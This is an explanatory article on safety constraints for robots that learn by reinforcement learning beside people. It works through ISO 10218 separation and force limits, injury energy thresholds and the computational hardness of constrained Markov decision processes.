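# Safety constraints for reinforcement learning in human-robot collaboration, and why they are hard to compute

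## The robot, the person and what a safety constraint is

In reinforcement learning, a robot learns a skill by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical score for the outcome, and adjusts its behaviour to score higher. In human-robot collaboration, a robot and a person work within reach of each other, for instance assembling a product or passing objects to each other. A robot that learns in this setting will make its mistakes close to someone it can injure, so engineers impose safety constraints, which are conditions on the robot's motion or on its contact with the person. Zhang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks*, divide the problem into safe exploration, while the robot is learning, and safe execution, once it is at work. A constraint that applies only after training does not protect the people who help train the robot.

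### A robot that learns to hand over parts

An example is a robot arm with seven joints that shares a table with a person and learns to hand over parts. Its *state* at any moment consists of twenty numbers: seven joint angles, seven joint speeds, and the three-dimensional position and velocity of the person's hand. Ten times a second, the robot chooses an *action*, which is a target speed for each joint, and a lower-level controller turns that target into motor commands every few milliseconds. The *reward* is 1 point when the person takes the part, minus 0.005 points for every time step. The *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, that takes in the twenty numbers and returns the seven target speeds. *Exploration* means trying actions other than those that look best so far, because the robot has no other way to find out whether they are better.

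The standard model for this is the Markov decision process, which describes sequential choice under uncertainty using five components: the set of states S, the set of actions A, the probability T(s, a, s′) that action a in state s leads to state s′, the reward r, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away (ten seconds, for this arm) counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one. Learning is the search for a policy with the highest expected total of discounted rewards.

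"Markov" means assuming that the current state and action contain everything relevant to what happens next. This assumption is hard to satisfy when a person is involved. Someone whose hand rests by the parts tray may be about to reach forward or scratch an ear, and the twenty numbers don't distinguish between the two. The model has to treat the difference as chance or allow for every motion the person could make.

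*Safe and Optimal Variable Impedance Control via Certified Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar and Prakash, 2025) describes a laboratory experiment close to this example, in which a seven-joint Franka arm learned to pass a stationery organiser to a seated person who was busy with a notebook and needed a pen. The robot learned both the path and how stiff or yielding the arm should be along it. Its controller ran at 1,000 cycles a second.

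### Four grades of constraint

Let F be the force in newtons between the gripper and the person's hand, with a limit of 50 N, which *ContactRL* (2025), a study of learned handovers, treats as safe for human contact. Define c = F − 50, so that c is positive exactly when the force exceeds the limit. Force limits of this kind belong to power and force limiting (PFL). Speed and separation monitoring (SSM) requires a minimum distance instead, which can be written the same way with a different c. Constraints differ in how strictly the robot must keep c at or below zero, and *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) gives formulas for the different levels of strictness.

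The weakest kind of constraint is a penalty, which subtracts points from the reward whenever c rises above zero. If the penalty is 0.01 points per newton, a handover that presses 20 N too hard loses 0.2 points. But if the rough approach also gains 0.25 points by saving five seconds, the robot learns to be rough. A larger penalty makes roughness less rewarding but doesn't rule it out. *ContactRL* included contact force in the reward in this way, then added a safety filter based on the arm's kinetic energy for work with people. The force stayed below 10 N over 360 trials with 12 participants, but this result reflects both the policy and the filter. It also doesn't guarantee that the force will always stay below that level. Even if the trials were independent, 360 without a violation would exclude only violation rates above roughly 0.8%, at 95% confidence.

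An average-cost constraint limits expected harm to E[Σ c] ≤ d, where the sum runs over one handover and c, in this example, is the force in newtons above the limit. A Markov decision process with such a constraint is called a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). With d = 1, a robot that stays within the force limit in 99 of every 100 handovers and exceeds it by 100 N in the other meets the constraint exactly, because the constraint limits the average and not the force in each handover.

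A probabilistic constraint requires Pr(c ≤ 0) ≥ p, and how much safety a given p provides depends on what it covers. Brunke and colleagues apply it to each time step. If violations at different steps are independent, a handover of 100 steps with p = 0.999 per step has only a 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90%, probability of staying within the limit throughout. The conditions attached to the probability matter just as much. *X-Safe* (2026), a method for robot arms, offers probabilistic guarantees against collision in quasi-static surroundings, meaning ones that hardly move, so its guarantees don't cover a person reaching across the table.

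A hard constraint requires c ≤ 0 at every step. It is the limiting case p = 1, and it is what most people have in mind when they call a machine safe. It can be guaranteed only under assumptions about how fast the hand can move, how accurately the camera locates it and how quickly the brakes act. Brunke and colleagues point out that safety guarantees can come only from the assumptions and structure built into the problem. In *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) add that the model behind a hard guarantee may be much simpler than reality, provided that it covers everything the real system can do. They also note that practitioners often weaken the condition to "legal" or "passive" safety, under which a collision that other parties make inevitable does not count against the robot. For example, the constraint still holds if the person walks into an arm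 that has already stopped.

### Changing an unsafe action

Penalties and average-cost limits work through training. For the stricter grades of constraint, engineers usually add a *safety filter*, which is any module between the policy and the robot that can change an action before the motors execute it. A *shield* is a safety filter that lets an action through only after checking it against a model of the robot and its surroundings.

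Krasowski and colleagues write the check as a function φ(s, a), which equals 1 if the check can prove action a safe in state s and 0 otherwise. Dangerous actions get a 0, but so do harmless actions that the check cannot prove safe. Forbidding these harmless actions is called *conservatism*, and checks that need little computation are usually conservative. An action passes only if every state it could lead to is safe and has at least one verified action. By induction, a robot that starts in a verified state always has a safe way to continue until the end of the task.

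Suppose the policy asks the gripper to approach the hand at 0.8 m/s and the check can verify speeds only up to 0.5 m/s.

- *Projection* moves the request to the nearest verified action, so the gripper approaches at 0.5 m/s.
- *Replacement* discards the request and substitutes some other verified action, either a random one or a *failsafe manoeuvre*, a prepared motion such as braking that brings the robot to a state that stays safe.
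- *Masking* acts earlier: it removes every speed above 0.5 m/s from the options before the policy chooses.

Masking, projection and replacement demand different amounts of computation. Masking requires a description of all the verified actions, and projection requires finding the verified action nearest to the proposed one. Replacement by a failsafe manoeuvre only requires checking the proposed action and having a fallback prepared in advance. Krasowski and colleagues conclude that the failsafe is the only workable form of replacement when there is no time to compute the set of verified actions.

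### What "tractable" means

A computation is tractable if one can afford it, and a learning robot draws on three separate budgets.

Computation done once, in advance, has the most time available, since a workstation can run overnight before the arm is switched on. It might compute a set of states within which the arm can always remain, so that each later check only has to confirm that the next states lie inside the set. The alternative is to predict, during operation, every state the robot could reach before it comes to a safe stop. This avoids the large advance computation but requires more computation during operation, when time is shortest.

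Training trials with a person take up that person's time, and a faster processor doesn't change this. At ten seconds each, 10,000 handovers take almost 28 hours. *A Human-Centered Safe Robot Reinforcement Learning Framework with Interactive Behaviors* (Gu, Kshirsagar and colleagues, 2023) describes real interaction as expensive and suggests large datasets and simulations as substitutes. It also calls discrepancies between simulation and reality inevitable, so some trials have to involve a real arm.

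The *control cycle* is the interval within which the next command must be ready. In the Franka experiment, which runs at 1,000 cycles a second, it lasts one millisecond. Any check on the command must fit within the cycle even in the worst case. A check that usually takes 0.3 milliseconds but occasionally takes 5 will occasionally leave the arm without a verified command.

A *closed form* is a solution given by a fixed formula, without iterative search. Kumar and Prakash use one to keep the motors within their limits. They scale down the adjustable part of the arm's stiffness and damping by a single factor. To find it, they do one division per joint and take the smallest result. If a joint needs 20 newton-metres of torque regardless, the adjustable part would add 100, and the motor can deliver 80, the result for that joint is (80 − 20)/100 = 0.6.

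A method runs in *polynomial time* if its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size. For example, a method that takes n³ steps for n joints needs 343 steps for seven joints and 2,744 for fourteen. The number of possible motions, however, *grows exponentially* with the number of time steps. If each of seven joints can slow down, hold its speed or speed up, there are 3⁷ = 2,187 combinations for one time step, which a computer can run through easily. There are about 4.8 million for two time steps and about 2.5 × 10³³ for ten, which is one second of motion for this arm.

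*NP* is the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. A problem is *NP-hard* if a polynomial-time method for solving it would yield one for every problem in NP. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another, in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026). Checking a proposed group takes 44,850 look-ups, one per pair, but nobody knows a way to find such a group that is significantly faster than trying them all. A robot faces the same difficulty when planning the shortest round trip past a number of parts bins, a task known as the travelling salesman problem. The best exact algorithms take roughly 2ⁿ steps for n bins, or about a million steps for 20 bins and a trillion for 40.

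Calling a problem NP-hard does not mean it has been proved to need exponential time. Whether polynomial-time methods exist for these problems is the P versus NP question, which is still open in December 2026. Most computer scientists expect the answer to be no, according to Basu and Sabin (2026) in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*. In October 2026 OpenAI published a proof that a stronger assumption, the exponential-time hypothesis, is false. The hypothesis held that 3-SAT, a basic NP-hard problem about logical formulas, needs time that grows as 2 to a fixed multiple of the number of variables. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains that the new algorithm offers nothing new for the travelling salesman problem. It gives no practical speed-up for 3-SAT either, since Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*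 that it amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, far more than any computer can store. For a robot designer, NP-hardness is still a warning that no known exact method can handle every large case. Small cases may still be quick to solve, and a polynomial-time method can still be too slow to finish within a millisecond.

### Why learning makes safety harder

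An engineer who programs a conventional arm knows its path before it moves, and can measure the clearances and set safe speeds in advance. A learning arm has no fixed path to inspect. Its policy changes with every update, so testing one version reveals little about the next, and its actions are close to random at the start of training. The underlying difficulty, according to Gu and colleagues, is that a robot learning without a model cannot avoid a destructive action until it has tried that action or a similar one. Learning this way is tolerable when the worst outcome is a dropped part.

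Random exploration also reaches extremes quickly. If a robot with seven joints adds bell-curve noise to each joint's target speed ten times a second, it makes 70 draws a second. Each draw has a 0.27% probability of deviating by more than three standard deviations, so a deviation that large occurs about every five seconds. Kumar and Prakash restrict the noise instead. They draw it once per trial and construct the stiffness and damping from it so that every possible draw meets a mathematical condition for stable motion, which makes every trial stable from the first one on. Their certificate covers stability and motor limits, but a minimum distance from the person and a maximum contact force need separate constraints.

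The difficulty continues after training. Krasowski and colleagues cite evidence that learned policies perform poorly in situations unlike those they were trained on, and people often create such situations.

Any remedy has to trade off the strength of the guarantee, the computation it takes, and how well the robot does its job. For example, a filter might have to keep the robot's arm clear of a person's hand for the next tenth of a second, assuming the hand moves no faster than 2 m/s. The simplest method is to keep the arm out of a sphere of radius 0.2 m around the hand. This takes one multiplication and holds for every motion within the assumption, but the sphere includes places the hand can't reach because of the person's elbow and shoulder, so the robot sometimes stops for harmless approaches. A detailed model of the human arm would prevent some of those stops but take longer to evaluate,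 perhaps longer than the control cycle allows. The designers could instead assume a limit of 1 m/s, because hands seldom move faster over a table. This would halve the radius and let the robot work faster, but it would turn a hard constraint into a probabilistic one.

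## Writing human safety as a condition a computer can check

A robot's controller cannot observe an injury before it happens, so it cannot directly check the rule "do not injure the person". It has joint angles, joint speeds and an estimate of where the person is. The c in a constraint c ≤ 0 must therefore be a formula in those quantities, based on a decision about how much contact a person can take. Factories can take both formulas and limits from ISO 10218, the international standard for industrial robots.

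### What ISO 10218:2025 requires

Part 1 of the standard is for robot manufacturers. Part 2 is for integrators, the firms that set up a robot for a particular job. New editions of both came out in February 2025. Until then, the details of how people and robots may share a space were in a separate guidance document, ISO/TS 15066:2016. Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues compared the texts in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (2026) and found that ISO 10218-2:2025 includes most of the guidance document's requirements, mainly in clause 5.14. The formula for a safe distance is now in Annex L, which is normative, so anyone who claims to follow the standard has to apply it. The limits on contact force and pressure are in Annex M, which is only informative, although the main text refers to it. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli report in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2026)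 that these limits carried over unchanged, so older research that cites ISO/TS 15066 still uses current numbers.

The 2025 edition also drops the term "collaborative robot" and treats collaboration as a property of the application, which includes the arm, the workpiece and the task program. A light arm with rounded edges may be harmless on its own but dangerous with a screwdriver in its gripper. This is awkward for a learning robot, since its policy presumably counts as part of the task program and changes with every update.

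The European Union listed both parts as harmonised standards on 7 September 2026, according to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*. A manufacturer who follows them can therefore presume compliance with the EU Machinery Directive requirements they cover. However, ISO (2025) excludes medical robots, household products and service robots open to the public from the scope of part 2, so it doesn't cover a robot that hands out cups in a kitchen.

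The standard offers two methods for a robot that moves by itself near a person. Speed and separation monitoring (SSM) treats any contact with a moving robot as a failure and keeps enough distance for the robot to stop before touching the person. Power and force limiting (PFL) permits contact but limits how hard it may be. A handover can use SSM while the arm travels, but it needs PFL at the end, when the person's hand closes on a part that the robot still holds.

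### The separation distance, term by term

SSM requires S ≥ S_p, where S is the measured distance between robot and person and S_p is the protective separation distance. Suppose a person walks towards the robot at 1.6 m/s while the robot moves towards the person at 1 m/s. The system needs 0.1 s to react, and the arm then brakes evenly to a stop in 0.3 s. The terms are:

- the person's movement until the robot has stopped: 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) = 0.64 m
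- the robot's movement before the brakes act: 1 × 0.1 = 0.10 m
- the robot's movement while braking, at half its initial speed on average: 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 m
- the error in measuring where the two are: 0.05 m

The sum is 0.94 m, and the constraint is c = 0.94 − S ≤ 0. The standard adds an intrusion allowance, because part of a body can get past a sensor before it is detected. For a light curtain, *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) gives the allowance from the related standard ISO 13855 as 8 × (d − 14) millimetres, where d is the curtain's detection capability in millimetres. With d = 30, the allowance is 12.8 cm, which raises the required distance to 1.07 m.

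It is easy to leave a term out of the formula. The version printed in *Using 3-D LiDAR Data for Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2024) omits the robot's braking distance. In the example, that version would give a distance of 0.79 m, which is 15 cm too short.

More than two thirds of the 0.94 m is the person's own movement, which the robot can't control. It can only shorten the time that movement has to continue. At half the speed and with the same brakes, the arm stops in 0.15 s and the required distance falls to 0.54 m. A controller can also use the relation in reverse, taking the measured distance and calculating the highest permissible speed. Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, give this as

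v_max = √(v_h² + (a T)² − 2a(C − S)) − aT − v_h

Here v_h is the person's speed (1.6 m/s in their settings), T the reaction time (0.15 s), a the braking deceleration (2.5 m/s²) and C a minimum distance that also allows for measurement error (0.25 m). With these values, the arm may approach at 1.02 m/s when the person is 1.5 m away, at 0.56 m/s from 1 m and at 0.25 m/s from 0.7 m. At 0.49 m it has to stand still. The formula is closed-form and takes almost no time to evaluate, but it assumes that the person keeps walking towards the robot at full speed. In a simulation of 15,000 seconds with recorded human movements, an arm following this rule averaged only 15% of its programmed speed.

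The inputs can also go out of date. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) works through a case in which the reaction time rises by 60 ms, braking weakens to 1.2 m/s² and the allowance for sensing error grows by 10 cm. The required distance rises by 0.956 m to about 2.86 m, with 0.70 m of that increase due to the weaker brakes. If the person is 2 m away, a check based on the old figures would still pass, even though the robot would be 0.86 m too close.

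### From a pain limit to a speed limit

PFL bases its limits on what each body part can tolerate. The limits in Annex M come largely from a University of Mainz study that measured the onset of pain under slow pressure at 29 body locations in 100 healthy adults. For contacts shorter than half a second, the limits are at least twice as high. The limit for a hand is then 280 N, far above the 50 N that *ContactRL* adopted for its handovers.

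Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues (2024) point out in *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* that robots which stop when they detect contact do so too late to reduce the first peak of force by much. The arm has to be slow enough before it touches anyone, so the limit on force has to be converted into a limit on speed.

Zanella and colleagues derive the conversion from a simple model. The robot is a mass m_R moving at speed v, the body part is a mass m_H at rest, and the flesh between them is a spring of stiffness k. The spring is most compressed at the moment when both masses move at the same speed. By then it has absorbed an energy of ½μv², where μ = m_R m_H / (m_R + m_H). A spring that pushes back with force F holds F²/2k. Equating the two at the maximum force gives

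v_max = F_max / √(μk)

The mass m_R is the robot's *effective mass*, the inertia a person would feel at the point of contact in the direction of the blow. It is usually much smaller than the arm's total mass because the joints yield on contact. Thumm and colleagues calculated 4.26 kg at the contact point for the Schunk arm in their experiments. ISO/TS 15066 lists the mass of a hand as 0.6 kg and its stiffness as 75 N/mm. With these values, the formula allows a speed of up to 1.4 m/s.

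That holds for a hand that can recoil. Zanella and colleagues treat a hand that is trapped against the table, and so can't recoil, as having infinite mass, so μ equals the full 4.26 kg and the permissible speed drops to 0.50 m/s. They add that the standard's own speed formula doesn't include the trapped case and accounts for the duration of contact only by adjusting the force limit.

### Edges and corners

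The standard's limits apply only to blunt contact over at least 1 cm², so they don't cover contact with a screwdriver held in a gripper. Kirschner, Micheler and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Safe Robot Use with Edged or Pointed Objects*, dropped weighted metal shapes onto pig claws in 351 tests and chicken drumsticks in another 117 to find which combinations of mass and speed damage a trapped hand. Kirschner, Yang and Elshani (2024), in *Towards Unconstrained Collision Injury Protection Data Sets*, used two pendulums and pig feet to study hands that are free to recoil.

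Thumm and colleagues drew on both studies for *SARA shield*, a safety filter that checks each planned motion before the arm carries it out. It compares the robot's kinetic energy with a threshold that depends on the body part, the shape of the contact and whether the person could be trapped. The table shows their thresholds for the hand. The speeds follow from v = √(2E/m) with an effective mass of 4.26 kg.

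| Shape that touches the hand | Energy limit, hand trapped | Speed | Energy limit, hand free | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt | 0.49 J | 0.48 m/s | 0.49 J | 0.48 m/s |
| Thin sheet | 0.11 J | 0.23 m/s | 0.9 J | 0.65 m/s |
| Wedge (the ridge of a prism) | 0.05 J | 0.15 m/s | 2.0 J | 0.97 m/s |
| Edge (the corner of a tetrahedron) | 0.02 J | 0.10 m/s | 0.375 J | 0.42 m/s |

A hand that can move away from an edge tolerates almost 19 times as much energy as one that can't, which allows a little over four times the speed. A robot that can't distinguish the two cases has to keep to 0.10 m/s, the limit for a trapped hand, whenever contact is possible.

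The table allows a free hand to take 2.0 J from a wedge but only 0.49 J from a blunt surface, even though a wedge does more harm at the same energy, because the two limits are based on different injuries. The blunt limit comes from the standard and marks the onset of pain, whereas the limits for wedges, edges and sheets mark visible damage to animal tissue, so a robot can stay within every limit in the table and still hurt someone.

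Heat treatment during slaughter toughens pig skin, which would make the thresholds too high, so the drop tests also included chicken. Kirschner, Huber and colleagues (2026) later ran 1,080 glancing collisions for *Energy-Based Injury Protection Database* and found fewer injuries than in head-on ones, so thresholds from head-on tests seem conservative for a free hand. They set each threshold at the 5th percentile of the energies at which an injury occurred, so some injuries in their data occurred at lower energies. A robot that never exceeds such a threshold satisfies a hard constraint on energy, but this gives the person only a probabilistic assurance against injury.

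### Disputes over the standard's shortcuts

The exact effective mass depends on the arm's posture and the direction of the blow, and calculating it requires a full model of the arm's mass distribution. ISO/TS 15066 instead approximates it as half the mass of all moving parts, plus the payload. *3D Collision-Force-Map for Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* (2020) criticises this for treating a changing quantity as fixed. *Energy Tank-based Control Framework for Satisfying the ISO/TS 15066 Constraint* (2023) argues that the approximation overestimates the mass in most cases and makes the speed limit "severely conservative", and *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (2023) also describes it as conservative. Zanella and colleagues accept that this happens, but they show that in some postures the true effective mass exceeds the estimate.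 The calculated speed limit is then too high, and the designer can't detect this without calculating the exact effective mass.

Measurements suggest that the mass is only part of the problem. Kirschner, Mansfeld and colleagues (2022), in *ISO/TS 15066*, drove four commercial arms into a device that imitates a trapped body part. For a Franka arm, the shortcut gives a mass of 5.54 kg and the detailed calculation 2.9 kg, so the permissible speeds against a trapped hand are 0.40 and 0.55 m/s. The force limit was 280 N, but the highest measured force was 289 N at the slower speed and 413 N at the faster one. The shortcut apparently came closer to the limit because its error offset others in the model. For a person's back, the same model mostly erred the other way, predicting over 100 N more than the device measured. The researchers think a realistic model would have to include how sensitively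 the robot detects contact and how far it travels while braking.

Kirschner and colleagues also found a contradiction in the 2016 text. It defines "quasi-static" contact in one place as contact with a trapped body part, and in another as such contact that also lasts for some time. A short blow to a trapped hand meets only the first definition. An integrator who classes it as "transient" and uses the mass of a free hand calculates speeds of around 1.3 m/s. The researchers didn't test those speeds because they expected forces above the 500 N their device could withstand.

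They advise measuring contact forces instead of calculating them. They estimate that this takes about 5.2 hours for three contact points and two body parts, and every change to the robot cell requires new measurements. That may be acceptable for an arm that runs one program for months, but a learning arm changes its motions many times a day, so it needs a limit that a computer can evaluate, even if the underlying model is imperfect.

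The other dispute is over whether contact below 0.25 m/s is safe. Thumm and colleagues read the final draft of the standard, ISO/FDIS 10218-2:2024, as treating it as safe, and they object that heavy arms and sharp tools can do harm at lower speeds. At 0.25 m/s, an effective mass of 4.26 kg has 0.13 J of kinetic energy. Under their thresholds, that is well within the blunt limit for a hand, but more than six times the limit for an edge against a trapped hand and above the 0.11 J allowed for blunt contact with the face. IBF Solutions lists reduced speed, with a maximum of 250 mm/s, as a mandatory safety function in the published edition. This requirement applies to the control system and doesn't establish that a collision at that speed is harmless.

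### Why the condition is awkward to compute

SARA shield combines the two methods into a single condition. For every link of the robot, every body part and every moment, either the link and the body part cannot be in the same place, or the link's kinetic energy is below the threshold. With the 18 body points that Parma and colleagues' camera tracks, even a simplified version involves comparing 126 pairs at each moment for an arm with seven links.

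The word "or" causes more trouble than the number of pairs. A set is *convex* if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside the set. Convex problems are comparatively easy to solve, because a search that keeps improving its answer in small steps will end at the best one. Suppose a person's forearm lies across the table and the gripper has to pass it with 0.2 m to spare. If x is the gripper's sideways position relative to the forearm, negative to the left, the condition is x ≤ −0.2 or x ≥ 0.2. Passing 0.3 m to the left or right is safe, but the average of those two paths goes through the arm. The safe set is in two pieces, so it is not convex. A search that starts on the left finds the best path on the left, even when a path on the right is shorter.

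Allowing the robot either to keep away or to move slowly also makes the set of safe states non-convex. Under Parma and colleagues' settings, approaching at 1 m/s from 1.5 m away satisfies SSM, and touching a free hand with an edge at 0.4 m/s satisfies PFL. Halfway between these two states, the robot is 0.75 m away and moving at 0.7 m/s. SSM allows only 0.31 m/s at that distance, and 0.7 m/s is also too fast for contact under PFL, so the state is unsafe under both rules. Each rule alone gives a convex set of safe distances and speeds in this example.

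The safe set also changes as the person moves. A person walking at 1.6 m/s covers 16 cm between two actions of a robot arm that updates its action ten times a second. A gap to the left of the person's forearm may have closed by the time the gripper arrives, so the robot has to solve the problem repeatedly, for the person's future positions.

### What a guarantee has to assume

A computer can verify these inequalities exactly and still be wrong about the person, because the numbers in them rest on assumptions. The main ones are these:

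- The person moves no faster than a stated speed. SARA shield assumes 1.6 m/s for every body part and cites DIN EN ISO 13855:2010. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* gives 1.6 m/s as the ISO 13855 value for a walking body and 2.0 m/s for a reaching hand or arm. Over the 0.4 s of the separation example, the difference is another 16 cm, and in a handover the hand is what gets closest.
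- The sensors locate the person with a known maximum error and a known maximum delay. Each extra 50 ms of delay lets someone walking at 1.6 m/s come 8 cm closer unnoticed. Parma and colleagues credit the specification IEC TS 61496-4-3:2022 with bringing certified systems for tracking people to the market. Thumm and colleagues used a laboratory motion-tracking system.
- The robot brakes and follows its planned path within known limits.
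- The person's body and the surroundings match the model. To judge whether someone could be trapped, SARA shield uses body measurements from DIN 33402-2:2020-12 that cover 95% of people, and it needs to be told about anyone larger. It also needs a map of every table and wall that could trap a person.
- The contact limits are right. SARA shield takes its blunt limits from the 2024 final draft of ISO 10218-2, and the tests on four robots used ISO/TS 15066:2016. The limits for edges come from animal tissue and have no standard behind them.
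- The person doesn't strike the robot. The separation formula allows for someone approaching at full speed, but SARA shield's energy check assumes that the two never close in on each other faster than the robot itself is moving. A 0.6 kg hand that swings into a stationary arm at 1.6 m/s carries 0.77 J of its own. That is more than the blunt limit of 0.49 J, and the robot could not have moved any more slowly.

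## Why exact solutions take too much computation

Once the safety condition is written as a formula, a designer would ideally compute the best policy that satisfies it. A standard method can do this for an average-cost constraint, and it is fast on small problems. But a robot arm next to a person has far too many states for this method, and some stricter constraints are hard to handle even with a single state.

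### The constrained Markov decision process as a linear program

*Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (McMahan, 2024) defines a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) with finitely many states, actions and time steps, and a cost for each action in each state. The aim is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward among those whose cost stays within a budget. If the budget applies to the expected cost and the policy may choose actions at random, the problem can be solved in polynomial time by linear programming, which maximises a weighted sum of unknowns while keeping other weighted sums within limits.

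The obvious unknowns would be the probabilities with which the policy picks each action. But the chance of reaching a later state is a product of such probabilities, and products are not linear. The program instead uses the *state-action frequency* x(s, a), which is the expected number of times that the robot takes action a in state s. With later times discounted by γ, the program is

maximise Σ r(s, a) x(s, a)

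subject to

- Σₐ x(s′, a) = μ(s′) + γ Σ T(s, a, s′) x(s, a) for every state s′
- Σ c(s, a) x(s, a) ≤ d
- x(s, a) ≥ 0 for every s and a

Here μ(s′) is the probability that the task starts in s′. The first condition requires the visits to each state to equal the starts there plus the discounted arrivals from all states, and the second is the cost limit. The solution also gives the policy, in which the robot in state s takes action a with probability x(s, a) divided by the sum of the frequencies of all actions in s. A problem with 100 states and 5 actions has 500 unknowns and 101 conditions, not counting the requirement that no x(s, a) be negative. An ordinary laptop can solve a problem of this size easily.

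The designer needs all the transition probabilities to write this program down, but a learning robot starts without them. Training methods for neural networks therefore search for the same optimum by trial and error, often by giving the cost an adjustable weight.

For example, suppose the robot makes a single choice between a fast and a slow handover. Fast earns 10 points and has a cost of 1, slow earns 4 points and has a cost of 0, and the expected cost may not exceed 0.2. The two frequencies are the probabilities of the two actions, which add up to 1, and the cost limit keeps the probability of fast at or below 0.2. The best policy chooses fast 20% of the time and slow 80% of the time, which earns 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 4 = 5.2 points on average. A *deterministic* policy always takes the same action in the same situation. It can't choose fast, because its expected cost would be 1, so it must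 choose slow, which earns 4 points.

Earning the extra 1.2 points makes the robot less predictable, because one handover in five is fast and the person can't know which one. McMahan prefers deterministic policies because people can predict them, and gives the example of a self-driving car that changes lanes at random to show the problem. The linear program needs little randomness. A solvable linear program of this kind has an optimal solution with no more positive unknowns than conditions. With S states and one cost limit there are S + 1 conditions, so some optimal policy mixes actions in at most one state, but removing the remaining randomness is the hard part.

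### The number of states

The linear program needs a finite list of states, so the designer has to divide each joint angle and joint speed into intervals. The arm in the handover example has seven angles and seven speeds. With 20 intervals for each, there are 20¹⁴, or about 1.6 × 10¹⁸, states. Each state has 2,187 combinations of joint actions, so the program has about 3.6 × 10²¹ unknowns. Including the position and velocity of one of the person's hands adds six more numbers, which raises the number of states to 20²⁰, or about 10²⁶.

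Twenty values are also too few. For a joint that turns through 360 degrees, each interval covers 18 degrees, which moves the end of a 0.8 m arm by 25 cm. A check that treats gripper positions 25 cm apart as the same can't ensure a clearance of 10 cm. Dividing every interval into ten multiplies the number of arm states by 10¹⁴.

In November 2026 OpenAI released a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming, which Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, lists among several major advances in the field. Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that the older guarantee allowed the number of arithmetic operations to grow with both the size of the program and the number of bits in the data. The new algorithm removes the dependence on bits, but it does not reduce the 3.6 × 10²¹ unknowns. The number of states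 grows exponentially with the number of joints, so a method that is polynomial in the number of states is still exponential in the number of joints.

### Running totals and the knapsack problem

Suppose the robot has three parts to hand over and can hand over each one quickly or slowly. A fast handover saves time but strains the person's wrist. It saves 9 seconds and adds 6 units of strain for the first part, and saves 7 seconds and adds 5 units for each of the other two. The total strain must never exceed 10 units.

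The best plan is to handle the first part slowly and the other two fast, which saves 14 seconds and uses the whole strain budget. A rule that picks parts in order of seconds saved per unit of strain speeds up the first part, which leaves too little budget for either of the others and saves only 9 seconds. Choosing which parts to speed up is the *knapsack problem*, in which one packs the most valuable set of items that a bag can carry. The number of possible plans doubles with each added part, from eight for three parts to about 1.1 trillion for 40.

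An *anytime constraint* requires the total cost so far to stay within the budget at every moment of every possible run. In *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, McMahan and Zhu (2023) prove that finding the best policy under such a constraint is NP-hard, even with one state, two actions and whole-number costs. They do this by encoding the knapsack problem, which is itself NP-hard. Each time step stands for one item, and the two actions are to take it or leave it.

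Choosing actions at random doesn't increase the reward under an anytime budget. A policy that sometimes breaks the budget violates the constraint, so every action it might take has to stay within the budget. The designer can then replace each random choice with the option that leads to the highest reward. In the earlier two-action example, an anytime budget of 0.2 rules out the 20/80 mixture and leaves the slow handover, which earns 4 points.

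An average-cost limit is easier because it lets the policy take a fraction of an item. The robot can be fast with the first part every time and with the second part 80% of the time. The average strain is then 6 + 0.8 × 5 = 10, and the average saving is 9 + 0.8 × 7 = 14.6 seconds. A deterministic policy must take each item whole or leave it, which is the knapsack problem again. Researchers have therefore known for about 25 years that finding the best deterministic policy under an average-cost limit is also NP-hard.

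A second constraint makes the problem harder: McMahan and Zhu prove that with two anytime constraints, even finding a policy that satisfies both is NP-hard, regardless of its reward. Suppose one constraint caps the strain at 10 and the other requires saving at least 14 seconds. Finding a policy that meets both then requires solving the knapsack problem.

These results concern costs that add up over time. The hard constraint c ≤ 0 has no running total, because c is calculated afresh at every step from the distance or the contact energy. McMahan and Zhu treat the avoidance of dangerous states as a special case with a budget of zero. The average-cost and anytime versions are then equivalent, because if costs are never negative and their average is zero, every run must have zero cost. A computer can solve this case by deleting every state in which c is positive, then every action that might lead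 to a deleted state, then every state that has no actions left, and repeating until nothing changes. Each round deletes at least one state, so there are at most as many rounds as states. The separation distance and the energy thresholds are constraints of this type, so their difficulty comes from the number of states. The knapsack problem arises when a designer limits an accumulating quantity, such as the heat in a brake or the strain on a wrist over a shift.

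### What approximation recovers

The knapsack problem becomes easy when the weights are coarse. If strain comes in whole units and the budget is 10, a computer only needs to track 11 possible totals after each handover. For 40 parts, that means a table of about 440 entries instead of a trillion plans. McMahan and Zhu generalise this by adding the running total to the state. Their method finds the exact optimum in polynomial time as long as the costs have few enough digits. Costs with many digits can be rounded, but rounding may affect the guarantee.

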